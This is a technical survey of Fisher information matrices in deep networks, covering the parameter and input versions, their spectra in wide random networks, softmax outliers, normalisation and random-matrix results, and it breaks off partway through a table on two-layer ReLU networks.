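# Fisher information spectra of deep networks and the sensitivity of classifiers to input perturbations

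## Fisher information for weights and for inputs

The Fisher information matrix, named after the statistician Ronald Fisher, measures how strongly a probability distribution responds to small changes in the quantities it depends on. Machine-learning researchers apply it to neural networks because many networks output a probability distribution. In the standard example, an image classifier takes an input x, a list of d pixel brightnesses, and outputs a probability for each of C classes, such as 0.92 for "cat" and 0.05 for "fox". These probabilities depend on both the image and the network's weights θ, the P numbers adjusted during training. A small change to either one shifts the probabilities, and the Fisher matrix gives the size of that shift for every direction of change.

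In deep networks, a few directions of change in the weights or the input tend to produce most of the shift in the output distribution. For inputs, this matters because classifiers that do well on ordinary images can fail on adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to cause errors. For weights, the most sensitive directions limit the step size in training and show which weights cannot be changed later without damaging what the network has learned.

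The last step of a classifier is nearly always the softmax function. The network first computes C raw scores, the logits f(x), and softmax turns them into probabilities:

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

Ollivier (2015), in *Riemannian metrics for neural networks I*, lists softmax as one of several fixed ways to interpret a network's outputs as a distribution. Another squares the outputs instead of taking their exponentials. Because a Fisher matrix is defined for a distribution, changing this last step gives the same network a different Fisher matrix.

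### How far a distribution moves

To speak of a "shift" in probabilities one needs a way to measure it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between a distribution p and another distribution q:

KL(p‖q) = Σ_c p_c log(p_c / q_c)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions p and q is zero when they agree and positive otherwise. One can think of it as the average extra surprise of a person who expects q when the outcomes follow p. It is not a true distance, because swapping p and q generally changes its value.

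If a coin lands heads with probability p, moving p from 0.5 to 0.51 gives a KL divergence of 0.00020 between the old coin and the new one. Moving p from 0.9 to 0.91 gives 0.00059, nearly three times as much for the same step. Fisher information accounts for the difference. It is the average, over outcomes, of the squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to p. Heads contributes p × (1/p)² and tails contributes (1 − p) × (1/(1 − p))², for a total of 1/(p(1 − p)). That is 4 at p = 0.5 and about 11.1 at p = 0.9. Half the Fisher information times the squared step gives 0.00020 and 0.00056, close to the exact divergences.

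The word "information" comes from estimation. *Quantum Information Techniques for Quantum Metrology* (2022) shows that, for the same coin, estimating p from the share of heads in N tosses gives an estimate with variance p(1 − p)/N, which is the reciprocal of N times the Fisher information. When the distribution changes sharply with p, a few tosses are enough to estimate p well.

A classifier, however, computes p from logits. For a yes/no label with logit z = log(p/(1 − p)), *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2025) gives the Fisher information with respect to z as p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so the order is reversed and the confident coin is now the less sensitive one. A value of Fisher information is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which quantity is being varied. The fall towards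 zero at high confidence is called saturation. The softmax probabilities are then so close to 0 or 1 that small changes in the logits barely affect them.

With many quantities to nudge, the single derivative becomes a gradient (the list of derivatives with respect to each quantity) and the square becomes a matrix. Write u for whatever one nudges. The Fisher matrix is then

E_{y∼p(y|u)} [ ∇_u log p(y|u) ∇_u log p(y|u)ᵀ ],

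where E stands for the average over labels y drawn from the model's own probabilities. The entry in row i and column j is the average product of the derivatives with respect to u_i and u_j. For a small nudge δ,

KL( p(·|u) ‖ p(·|u + δ) ) ≈ ½ δᵀ (Fisher matrix) δ.

In the expansion of log p(y|u + δ) around u, the constant term cancels. The term linear in δ averages to zero, because Σ_y p(y|u) ∇log p(y|u) equals Σ_y ∇p(y|u), and the probabilities always sum to one. This leaves the second-order term, in which the average second derivative of −log p is the Fisher matrix. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, notes that swapping the two arguments of the KL divergence leaves this term unchanged, so the divergence is approximately symmetric for small δ. The approximation requires the probabilities to be twice differentiable at u, as Sengupta and Anastasio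 (2026) state in *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers*, and it becomes less accurate as δ grows.

Karakida, Akaho and Amari leave out the ½ in both *Universal Statistics of Fisher Information in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) and *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants in deep neural networks* (2019). Their Fisher information matrix is the usual one, so its eigenvalues need no correction, but converting an eigenvalue into a KL divergence requires restoring the ½.

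### Directions and their eigenvalues

Nobody learns much from a large matrix by looking at its entries. It is easier to read in terms of a well-chosen set of directions. For a symmetric matrix, which every Fisher matrix is, one can always find perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … that the matrix only stretches: multiplying u_i by the matrix gives λ_i u_i, the same direction with its length scaled by λ_i. These directions are the eigenvectors, and the numbers λ_i are the eigenvalues. Any nudge δ splits into amounts a₁, a₂, … along the eigenvectors, and Sengupta and Anastasio write out what follows:

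δᵀ (Fisher matrix) δ = λ₁a₁² + λ₂a₂² + …

Each eigenvalue therefore measures the sensitivity along its eigenvector. Suppose a classifier has two input pixels, three classes, and a Fisher matrix with 5 in both diagonal entries and 4 in the other two. One eigenvector brightens both pixels equally and has eigenvalue 9. The other brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount, and has eigenvalue 1. A perturbation of length 0.1 gives a KL divergence of about 0.045 along the first eigenvector and 0.005 along the second. Brightening only the left pixel by 0.1 combines the two directions and gives about 0.025.

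The spectrum of a Fisher matrix F is its set of eigenvalues, none of which is negative because vᵀFv is an average of squares for any vector v. The largest, λmax, is the leading eigenvalue, and a small nudge along its eigenvector changes the output distribution at least as much as any other nudge of the same length. In many networks the spectrum consists of a few large eigenvalues, the outliers, and many small ones, the bulk. The worst nudge then changes the output distribution much more than a typical nudge does. If an image has 784 pixels and only one eigenvalue is above zero, a small nudge along that eigenvector produces 784 times the KL divergence that a random nudge of the same length produces on average.

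The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary. Moving forwards or backwards along it gives the same value of δᵀ(Fisher matrix)δ, although one direction may make the correct class more probable and the other less. In *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018) perturb images along the leading eigenvector, so they have to check the loss and flip the sign if the loss went down.

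### Two matrices for one classifier

The general definition gives two matrices for a classifier, one for each thing that can move. The parameter Fisher matrix is

F = E_x E_{y∼p(y|x,θ)} [ ∇_θ log p(y|x,θ) ∇_θ log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ ]

and the input Fisher matrix is

G(x) = E_{y∼p(y|x,θ)} [ ∇_x log p(y|x,θ) ∇_x log p(y|x,θ)ᵀ ].

Fisher information with respect to the weights θ follows the original statistical use, in which θ is the unknown to estimate. For Fisher information with respect to the input, Zhao and colleagues treat the image as the parameter, because the weights are fixed after training and an attacker can change only the image.

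*On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) uses a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units on the MNIST handwritten digits. With 28 × 28 input pixels and ten outputs, the network has 478,410 weights and biases.

| | Parameter Fisher matrix F | Input Fisher matrix G(x) |
|---|---|---|
| What one nudges | the weights, for all inputs at once | the pixels of one input |
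| What one holds fixed | the inputs | the weights |
| What one averages over | labels from the model, and inputs | labels from the model only |
| How many there are | one per network | one per input |
| Size for the digit classifier | 478,410 × 478,410 | 784 × 784 |

Even for this small network, F has about 229 billion entries, which take up nearly a terabyte at four bytes each. G(x) has about 615,000 entries. That number grows quickly with input resolution, reaching 4.3 billion for a 256 × 256 scan, but one never has to write out G(x) because at most C − 1 of its eigenvalues are nonzero.

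The last average in the table, for G(x), is over the label alone, not over random weights or a population of images, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. A test set of 10,000 images therefore yields 10,000 input Fisher matrices, each with its own spectrum. Karakida and colleagues also study an input metric, A, for small changes to the input and the hidden activations. A is averaged over many inputs and in its basic form measures changes in the logits, so theorems about A don't automatically apply to G(x). Notation also varies. Zhang and colleagues write F(x) for G(x), as do Sengupta and Anastasio, who use the letter G for one of its factors.

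### Two meanings of "empirical"

The definition of F contains an average over all inputs, which researchers approximate in practice by averaging over N images. Karakida and colleagues call the result the "empirical FIM" (for Fisher information matrix), following usage in statistics. The labels still come from the model rather than from the data. The matrix approaches the population version as N grows.

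In most machine-learning papers the "empirical Fisher" is another matrix altogether. It drops the average over the model's labels and uses, for each image, the one label that the dataset records:

(1/N) Σ_n ∇_θ log p(y_n|x_n,θ) ∇_θ log p(y_n|x_n,θ)ᵀ

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, clarify how different communities use these names. What Karakida and colleagues call the empirical FIM, they call the Fisher. They also point out that the version with recorded labels is not a sampling estimate of F, because those labels are not drawn from the model. Drawing one label per image from the model's probabilities gives an unbiased estimate with no more computation. "Observed-label matrix" is a safer name for the recorded-label version.

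The observed-label version can be far from the Fisher information. Suppose a two-class model gives probability 0.9 to the first class. The squared derivative of the log-probability with respect to the logit is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 for the first label and 0.9² = 0.81 for the second. The Fisher information for the logit averages these using the model's probabilities, which gives 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, or p(1 − p), as for the coin. The observed-label version uses only the value for the recorded label, so it is nine times too small if the dataset records the first class and nine times too large if it records the second.

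These errors cancel over many images if there is enough data and the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels. Kunstner and colleagues doubt that deep networks meet these conditions, because a network large enough to fit nearly every training label drives each recorded-label gradient towards zero. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the observed-label matrix is close to F. In their logistic-regression examples, the two matched at the minimum for a model with 73% accuracy whose assumptions held, but the observed-label matrix could be badly wrong for models that violated the assumptions and had accuracies of 85% or more.

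How much an approximation to F matters in practice depends on the use. Van de Ven tested elastic weight consolidation, a method that preserves a network's old skills by penalising changes to weights with large diagonal entries in F. On five successive two-class tasks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, final accuracy over 30 runs averaged 84.91% with F computed exactly, 83.28% with observed labels and 69.53% without the penalty. The gap between the first two is only about 1.6 times its standard error if the runs are treated as independent, so it is only suggestive. The scale of the matrix is a bigger concern when comparing spectra. A popular shortcut sums the gradients of 128 images before squaring, and on digit tasks it needed a penalty strength orders of magnitude larger than the exact version did. Differences in normalisation can also mislead. Kunstner and colleagues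 sum over images, as does Sun, while Karakida and colleagues average, and a sum over 50,000 images has eigenvalues 50,000 times as large as the average.

For inputs, too, using the observed label gives a different matrix from averaging over classes. It reduces G(x) to the loss gradient times its transpose, which has one nonzero eigenvalue, with the loss gradient as its eigenvector. Zhao and colleagues say they average over the "observed empirical distribution", but their formula weights each class by the model's probability, so they compute G(x).

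### When F is the Hessian of the loss

Many measurements of weight spectra concern the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves. For the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y|x,θ) averaged over the training images, the chain rule splits the Hessian H into two parts:

H = F + average over images of Σ_c (p_c − y_c) ∇²_θ f_c(x)

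Here F is the average over the same images, and y_c is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. Martens shows that the first part is exactly F, because the second derivative of the loss with respect to the logits is the softmax covariance Q(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ, which does not depend on the label. So F equals H whenever the second part vanishes. This happens everywhere if the logits are linear in the weights, as in logistic regression, and for any network that fits every training label perfectly. The second part also averages out over a large dataset whose labels follow the model's probabilities. Elsewhere F and H differ, and early in training H can have negative eigenvalues, which F cannot. They can differ even at a minimum of the loss, because the gradients of different images cancel there while the individual errors p_c − y_c remain.

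A softmax classifier approaches a perfect fit only as its logits grow without limit. Q(p) goes to zero in that limit, so F and H agree there because both go to zero. With squared error, F generally stays above zero at a perfect fit, and Karakida and colleagues mainly consider this setting when they equate F with the Hessian. The relation is simpler for inputs if the logits are piecewise linear in x, as in a plain network of ReLU units (which output the larger of zero and their input). The second part is then zero at almost every x, and G(x) is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the image.

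### From sensitivity to robustness

Adversarial perturbations change the input and not the weights, so F does not directly describe their effect. There may be an indirect connection, because the Fisher matrices for weights and for inputs both contain the signals that backpropagation carries from the logits down to the first layer. A network in which those signals are large could have large eigenvalues in both matrices. But the weight gradients multiply the signals by each layer's activations, and the input gradient multiplies them by the first layer's weights, so the two spectra need not rise and fall together.

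G(x) looks much closer to a measure of robustness, and several groups treat it as one. Zhao and colleagues interpret a larger eigenvalue as greater vulnerability along its eigenvector. Zhang and colleagues propose the leading eigenvalue, averaged over a dataset, as a measure of robustness that doesn't require running an attack, and *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) uses the same matrix in training on perturbed images. But G(x) describes how fast the probabilities change at one point, while robustness concerns the margin, the distance from an input to the nearest point where the predicted class changes. Sengupta and Anastasio warn that the effect of a finite perturbation also depends on its sign, on the margin, and on how the classifier behaves beyond the quadratic approximation. The spectra for weights and for inputs measure different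 kinds of sensitivity, and neither measures the margin.

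## Theory of wide random networks

Researchers saw lopsided weight spectra in experiments long before anyone could derive them. A derivation now exists for one setting, networks with random weights and very wide layers. Width helps because a sum over thousands of units is usually close to its average, which can be calculated. Karakida and colleagues used this in *Universal Statistics* to calculate the mean, second moment and maximum of the eigenvalues of F, the parameter Fisher matrix, for networks of any fixed depth.

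### The model

The network has L layers of weights. Layer l multiplies the previous layer's activations h^(l−1) by a weight matrix, adds biases to get the pre-activations u^l, and applies an activation function φ, such as ReLU or tanh, to get h^l. The input x is h^0, and the last layer has no activation function, so its C outputs are the logits f. Layer l has α_l M units. In the theory, M goes to infinity while the depth, the ratios α_l and the number of outputs C stay fixed.

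The weights feeding each layer are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance σ_w² divided by the width of the layer below. The biases are Gaussian with variance σ_b². Dividing the weight variance by the width keeps the pre-activations at a moderate size at any width, and practitioners initialise real networks similarly. The N inputs are also random, with independent Gaussian pixels of variance one. They have no edges, objects or classes, so none of the results below come from the structure of real images.

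The simplest version treats the outputs as the mean of a Gaussian distribution with unit variance, which corresponds to training with squared error. F then contains no probabilities at all:

F = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_k ∇_θ f_k(x_n) ∇_θ f_k(x_n)ᵀ

### Four averages per layer

The gradient of a logit with respect to one weight is a product of two numbers, δ_i h_j. Here h_j is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from, and δ_i is the backpropagated signal at the unit it goes to, meaning the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit's pre-activation. To know how gradients behave across images, it is enough to know how large the h's and δ's are and how much they overlap between two images. Four averages per layer hold this information. Karakida and colleagues call them order parameters, the physicists' term for a few averages that describe a large system:

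- q̂₁, the average squared activation in a layer for one image;
- q̂₂, the average product of the activations for two different images;
- q̃₁, the sum of the squared backward signals in a layer for one image;
- q̃₂, the sum of the products of the backward signals for two different images.

A pre-activation is a sum of many independent random terms, so in a wide network it is Gaussian. For two images, the pre-activations u and v of the same unit in layer l+1 have variance σ_w² q̂₁(l) + σ_b² and covariance σ_w² q̂₂(l) + σ_b². The next layer's averages follow by integrating over this Gaussian pair:

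q̂₁(l+1) = E[φ(u)²], q̂₂(l+1) = E[φ(u)φ(v)]

The recursion starts from q̂₁(0) = 1 and q̂₂(0) = 0, because the pixels have variance one and different inputs are unrelated. The backward averages start from 1 at the output and run down through the layers, with u and v now standing for the pre-activations of layer l:

q̃₁(l) = σ_w² q̃₁(l+1) E[φ′(u)²], q̃₂(l) = σ_w² q̃₂(l+1) E[φ′(u)φ′(v)]

The backward recursion was originally derived by assuming that backpropagation uses a fresh random draw of the weights, although it actually uses the same weights as the forward pass. According to Karakida, Akaho and Amari (2019), in *The Normalization Method for Alleviating Pathological Sharpness in Wide Neural Networks*, Greg Yang has since proved the recursions without this assumption for activation functions whose slopes grow no faster than a polynomial.

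A ReLU network with three weight layers of equal width, σ_w² = 2 and no biases illustrates the recursions. For ReLU, E[φ′(u)φ′(v)] is the probability that u and v are both positive.

| | Input | Hidden layer 1 | Hidden layer 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q̂₁ (activation size) | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| q̂₂ (activation overlap) | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | – |
| q̃₁ (backward size) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| q̃₂ (backward overlap) | – | 0.302 | 0.603 | 1 |

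Although the two inputs are unrelated, their activations in the second hidden layer overlap by about half, because ReLU activations are never negative and so the average product of two of them is positive.

The order parameters combine into two constants. With α = α₁α₀ + α₂α₁ + … + α_{L−1}α_{L−2}, the number of parameters P is about αM², and

κ₁ = Σ_l (α_{l−1}/α) q̃₁(l) q̂₁(l−1), κ₂ = Σ_l (α_{l−1}/α) q̃₂(l) q̂₂(l−1),

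where each sum runs over the L weight layers. In the ReLU example α = 2, κ₁ = ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5 and κ₂ = ½(0 + 0.603 × 0.318 + 0.494) ≈ 0.343. Up to a common factor αM, κ₁ is the squared length of one image's gradient and κ₂ is the dot product of two images' gradients. The ratio κ₂/κ₁, here 0.23, is therefore the cosine of the angle between them. Two random vectors with two million entries would normally be almost exactly perpendicular, so a cosine of 0.23 is large.

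### The dual matrix

F is too big to handle directly, but it has the form RRᵀ, where each column of R is the gradient of one output on one image, divided by √N. The much smaller matrix F* = RᵀR, which Karakida and colleagues call the dual of F, has the same nonzero eigenvalues. F* has one row and one column for each image-output pair, and each entry is the dot product of two gradients divided by N.

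For a single output, the dot product for images n and m splits layer by layer into (Σ_i δ_i(n)δ_i(m)) × (Σ_j h_j(n)h_j(m)). These are the order parameters, up to the layer's width, and summing over the layers gives αMκ₁ if n = m and αMκ₂ if not. So

F* ≈ (αM/N) K,

where K is an N × N matrix with κ₁ on the diagonal and κ₂ everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are easy to find. The vector of all ones is an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ₁ + (N−1)κ₂. Every vector whose entries sum to zero is an eigenvector with eigenvalue κ₁ − κ₂, and there are N−1 independent vectors of this kind.

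Suppose κ₁ = 1, κ₂ = 0.5, α = 2, M = 1000, N = 100 and C = 1. The network has about two million parameters. The largest eigenvalue of F is (2 × 1000/100) × (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 1010, and 99 others equal (2 × 1000/100) × 0.5 = 10. The rest are zero because F is a sum of 100 rank-one matrices. The trace is 1010 + 990 = 2000, so one direction among about two million accounts for about half of the total sensitivity.

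With C outputs, the general results for a wide network are:

- mean eigenvalue: κ₁C/M
- mean squared eigenvalue: αC [ ((N−1)/N) κ₂² + κ₁²/N ]
- largest eigenvalue: λmax = α [ ((N−1)/N) κ₂ + κ₁/N ] M

The mean eigenvalue shrinks as 1/M, the mean squared eigenvalue stays of order one, and λmax grows in proportion to M. In the example, they are 0.001, 0.515 and 1010. If the number of images went to infinity, λmax would only fall from 1010 to 1000, while the remaining 1000 of the trace would spread over more and more small eigenvalues. Because the eigenvalues cannot be negative and their sum is fixed at 2000, at most 2000 of the two million could exceed 1 even then.

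The number of outputs, C, affects the multiplicity of λmax but not its value. Different outputs have separate last-layer weights, so the gradients of different logits are nearly perpendicular. The dual matrix then splits into C separate blocks, each a copy of (αM/N)K, and λmax occurs C times. The argument requires C to stay small compared with the width. If C grows in proportion to M, Karakida and colleagues show only that λmax lies between order M and order M².

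Karakida and colleagues' *Normalization Method* paper identifies the eigenvectors of λmax as the mean gradients E[∇_θ f_k] over the images, one for each output k. The eigenvalue is the squared length of each mean gradient. A step along the gradient for output k raises logit k for all images together. The weight directions to which the network is most sensitive therefore shift a whole class score up or down, rather than changing how the network tells one image from another.

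The formula describes the limit of large width, and Karakida and colleagues tested it at finite width. They computed the eigenvalues for tanh, ReLU and linear networks with three weight layers, one output and 100 Gaussian inputs, using 100 random seeds at each width. The mean, mean square and maximum all agreed with the formulas when the networks were wide, and the mean agreed even when they were narrow. The results also agreed when they fixed the width and varied the number of images. The formula is less reliable for the smaller eigenvalues. The entries of the dual matrix fluctuate by an amount of order √M/N, about 0.3 in the example. Independent fluctuations of this size in a 100 × 100 matrix would spread the 99 equal eigenvalues over several units on either side of 10, but would hardly change the largest eigenvalue, 1010.

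When N grows along with M, these fluctuations set the size of the second group. For N = M, the *Normalization Method* paper shows that the next eigenvalue after the C largest lies between a constant and a multiple of √M. In the example, leaving out two unknown constants, the range is 1 to about 32, compared with 1000 for λmax. The gap between this eigenvalue and λmax therefore grows as the network gets wider.

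λmax limits the learning rate of gradient descent. Near a minimum with zero error, each step of size η multiplies the distance from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the distance grows if η exceeds 2/λ. Convergence therefore requires η < 2/λmax, which is 0.002 in the example, and doubling the network's width halves this limit. Karakida and colleagues trained networks of many widths on Gaussian data and on MNIST, and training diverged at learning rates above the limit they had calculated from the initial weights.

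### Softmax outputs

A classifier trained with cross-entropy has softmax outputs, and its parameter Fisher matrix has the softmax covariance Q(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ between the two gradients:

F = (1/N) Σ_n Σ_{k,k′} Q_n(k,k′) ∇_θ f_k(x_n) ∇_θ f_{k′}(x_n)ᵀ

Here Q_n is Q(p) for image n. Karakida and colleagues extend the dual-matrix argument to softmax outputs in *Pathological spectra of the Fisher information metric and its variants*. No eigenvalue of Q(p) exceeds 1, so each eigenvalue of the softmax version is at most as large as the corresponding one for linear outputs. The eigenvalues scale with width as before, with a mean of order 1/M and a maximum of order M.

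Anyone who wants to use the exact coefficients should recompute them, because the preprint appears to contain two misprints. The mean eigenvalue follows from the trace. Each image contributes αMκ₁/N for each class k, multiplied by p_k(1 − p_k), so

mean eigenvalue = (κ₁/M) × [1 − average over images of Σ_k p_k²].

The preprint has an extra factor C. Take ten classes and a network that gives each of them probability 0.1. The largest eigenvalue of Q(p) is then 0.1, so the mean eigenvalue cannot exceed a tenth of the linear value, which is 10κ₁/M. The corrected formula gives 0.9κ₁/M and respects this limit, while the preprint's gives 9κ₁/M. (The appendix has yet another expression, which matches neither.)

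The other slip concerns the mean squared eigenvalue, α(β₂κ₂² + β₃κ₁²/N). The coefficient β₂ sums a quantity over all pairs of different images,

β₂ = (1/N²) Σ_{n≠m} Σ_{k,k′} Q_n(k,k′) Q_m(k,k′),

but the preprint divides by N instead of N². Its version grows in proportion to the number of images, and for the ten-class network above it would pass the linear-output value, an upper limit, at a little over 100 images. The appendix derivation has the right factor. Karakida and colleagues also report that their theoretical curves matched experiments on networks of width up to 1000 with ten classes and 100 images, where an error of a factor of 100 would have been obvious. The calculation is probably sound and the mistake typographical.

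The C largest eigenvalues are all equal in the limit for linear outputs, but softmax makes them unequal. Along the C mean gradients, the softmax Fisher matrix is, to leading order, the linear-output λmax times the average of Q(p) over the images, so the outliers are λmax times the eigenvalues of that average. Suppose there are three classes, every image gets probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the linear-output λmax is 1010 as before. The eigenvalues of Q(p) are 0.334, 0.126 and 0, so the softmax network has outliers at about 338 and 127, compared with three at 1010 for linear outputs.

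The zero occurs in general, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. A step along the sum of the C mean gradients raises all logits together, so it does not change the probabilities. Karakida and colleagues state a theorem that there are C eigenvalues of order M, but their proof does not account for this direction. When the number of images grows with the width, only C − 1 outliers of order M remain. The difference is small for ten classes, but for two classes it leaves one outlier instead of two.

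In an experiment with tanh networks of width 1000 and ten classes, the ten largest eigenvalues spread over a wide range above the bulk, whereas with linear outputs they formed a separate clump around the predicted value.

The outliers shrink as the softmax saturates. If the probabilities in the three-class example sharpen to (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the two outliers fall to about 30 and 10. Karakida and colleagues observed this effect when they used gradient descent to train a network of width 2000 with two outputs on 100 Gaussian inputs labelled by another random network. The largest eigenvalue of the linear-output matrix stayed the same, while that of the softmax matrix changed with the probabilities and approached zero as the network fitted the labels. In networks this wide the gradients hardly change during training, so nearly all of the fall came from Q(p). A small λmax late in training can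 therefore reflect only the network's confidence. Cross-entropy also has no single critical learning rate, because the curvature changes during training.

### What "universal" covers

Karakida and colleagues call their statistics universal because the same formulas hold for any fixed depth, any proportions between the layer widths, and a wide class of activation functions, even if these differ from layer to layer. The values of κ₁ and κ₂ depend on all these choices, but the scaling with M is the same.

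The scaling has an exception when κ₂ is zero, because the dual matrix is then diagonal to leading order and no eigenvalue stands out. This happens when a network has no biases and its activation functions average to zero over a Gaussian input, as tanh and the identity do. Karakida and colleagues call such networks centred. In these networks, unrelated inputs stay unrelated in every layer, and λmax no longer has to grow with the width if the number of images grows too. Adding biases brings the outliers back, because a bias adds the same number to a unit's pre-activation for every image. ReLU and sigmoid networks have the outliers even without biases.

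The recursions start from q̂₂(0) = 0 only because the Gaussian inputs are independent. Raw photographs have all-positive pixel values, so different images overlap and q̂₂(0) is positive, which makes κ₂ positive even in a centred network. Whether a real network is an exception therefore also depends on how its data were preprocessed.

The growth of λmax with M also depends on how the weights are parameterised. The neural tangent kernel, which describes how very wide networks learn, is the dual matrix without the factor 1/N. Studies of this kernel usually write each weight as σ_w/√M times a number of order one and treat that number as the parameter. A step of a given length in the parameters then changes the actual weights by far less, and λmax does not grow with the width, although the kernel's largest eigenvalue grows with the number of images. Leaving the biases aside, this parameterisation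 multiplies every eigenvalue in the example by the same factor. It therefore preserves the ratio of 101 between the largest eigenvalue and the rest, which makes the ratio a better quantity than λmax for comparing networks.

The theorems cover trained networks only when the weights barely move during training. They do not cover convolutional or residual architectures, though Karakida and colleagues expect the method to extend to those. They also assume a fixed depth. In very deep networks the order parameters can grow exponentially from layer to layer, so they can no longer be treated as constants. How much of the theory holds after real training has to be measured. The dual-matrix method also applies to the averaged input metric A, whose largest eigenvalue stays of order one as the width grows.

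### Removing the outliers

Since the outliers come from the mean gradient, subtracting the mean should remove them. The *Normalization Method* paper analyzes this for a last layer that replaces each output f_k with f_k − E[f_k], where the mean is over all the images. The new gradients have zero mean, so this changes F from the second-moment matrix of the original gradients to their covariance matrix.

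In the running example, the eigenvalue of 1010 drops to zero and the 99 eigenvalues of 10 remain, so the trace falls from 2000 to 990. The benefit depends on the number of images. With N fixed, the largest remaining eigenvalue is α(κ₁ − κ₂)M/N, which still doubles when the width doubles. When N grows in proportion to M, Karakida and colleagues prove that λmax is at most of order √M. In their experiments with N = M, λmax didn't grow with the width.

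Batch normalisation in the last layer includes this subtraction. It also divides each output by its standard deviation, which in the paper's analysis changes λmax only by a constant factor. Batch normalisation in the hidden layers alone leaves λmax of order M if the activation functions are non-negative, because the gradients for the last layer's weights are the activations of the layer below, and these still overlap between images.

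Layer normalisation also fails to remove the most sensitive direction, because it subtracts the mean over a layer's units for each image, not the mean over images.

The effect of the removal was visible in training. With a squared loss and 1000 Gaussian inputs, the largest usable learning rate for an ordinary ReLU network fell as the width rose, but with mean subtraction it did not depend on the width. The calculation averages over the whole training set, whereas practitioners normalise over small batches, so the result suggests how batch normalisation behaves in practice but does not prove it.

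### The bulk

The mean-field formulas give the mean, mean square and maximum of the Fisher information eigenvalues, but not their full distribution. Random matrix theory, which studies the eigenvalues of large matrices with random entries, gives the full distribution for simpler networks.

Pennington and Worah (2018), in *The Spectrum of the Fisher Information Matrix of a Single-Hidden-Layer Neural Network*, derive the exact limiting spectrum for one hidden layer. Their network has n inputs, n hidden units and n outputs, no biases, and an activation function with zero Gaussian mean. They assume squared loss and infinitely many Gaussian data points. This network is centred by Karakida and colleagues' definition, so its spectrum has no outliers and every eigenvalue stays bounded as n grows.

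For a linear activation function, exactly half of the 2n² eigenvalues are zero and the rest spread between 0 and 8. The zeros arise because the network's output depends on its two weight matrices only through their product. Multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by its inverse preserves this product, which gives n² directions in weight space that leave the output unchanged.

Three constants determine the whole spectrum: η = E[φ²], η′ = E[φ′²] and ζ = (E[φ′])², where φ is the activation function and the expectations are over a standard Gaussian. The smallest eigenvalue is η − ζ, which is positive for every nonlinear φ, so a nonlinear activation removes all the zero eigenvalues. The spectra below are for φ scaled so that η = 1.

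| Activation function | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 8 |
| Error function, rescaled | 0.086 | 7.51 |
| ReLU, shifted to zero mean | 0.267 | 6.38 |
| Best quadratic | 0.923 | 2.25 |

Pennington and Worah show that the "best quadratic" activation function, (x + √6(x² − 1))/√13, minimises the ratio of the mean squared eigenvalue to the square of the mean. This ratio equals 1 when all eigenvalues are the same. Their formulas give a ratio of 3 for a linear network, the worst case, and about 1.1 for the quadratic. In networks of width 128, they varied the activation function and measured how much the loss fell after one gradient step of the best possible size. The fall tracked the ratio closely. They warn that the smallest eigenvalues approach their limit slowly, so simulations of small networks can misrepresent that end of the spectrum.

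Deep networks are harder to analyze. Hayase and Karakida (2020) study them in *The Spectrum of Fisher Information of Deep Networks Achieving Dynamical Isometry* under different simplifications. They compute F for a single input, use random orthogonal weight matrices instead of Gaussian ones, and give every layer, including the output, M units. Dynamical isometry means that all singular values of the network's input-to-output Jacobian equal one, so signals neither grow nor shrink with depth.

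Their dual matrix H, scaled by 1/M, obeys a recursion over the layers:

H_{l+1} = q̂_l I + W_{l+1} D_l H_l D_l W_{l+1}ᵀ

Here q̂_l is the average squared activation, I is the identity matrix and D_l is the diagonal matrix of activation slopes. If q̂_l is 1, if nearly all the slopes are 1 and if W_{l+1} is orthogonal, then the second term has nearly the same eigenvalues as H_l, and the first term adds 1 to each. After L layers every nonzero eigenvalue is close to L. Hayase and Karakida prove that the eigenvalues concentrate at the maximum and that the maximum grows linearly with depth. For three weight layers they obtain the whole distribution. For example, if 95% of the units in each hidden layer are on the sloped part of the activation function, 90% of the eigenvalues equal the maximum.

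So a network can pass signals perfectly and still become more sensitive to its weights with every added layer. Accordingly, Hayase and Karakida found that the learning rate for training on one example at a time must fall as 1/L. Their spectrum has no outliers, as expected for a single image, because the outliers of Karakida, Akaho and Amari come from gradients that different images share.

### Exact results for two-layer networks

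Two 2025 papers derive individual eigenvalues for small architectures and together show what the outliers and the bulk correspond to. *Neural Tangent Kernels and Fisher Information Matrices for Simple ReLU Networks* (Takeuchi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2025) studies a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with d Gaussian inputs and one output. The hidden weights are fixed at random values and only the output weights are parameters, so F does not depend on the parameters' values. With many more than d² hidden units, the eigenvalues of F fall into groups. The table gives the group sizes for d = 784, the number of pixels in an image of a handwritten digit.

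| What the direction adds to the output | Eigenvalue | Value at d = 784 | How many | Share of the trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A multiple of the input's length, \|x\| | (2d+1)/4π | 125 | 1 | 32% |
| A linear function of x | 1/4 | 0.25 | 784 | 50% |
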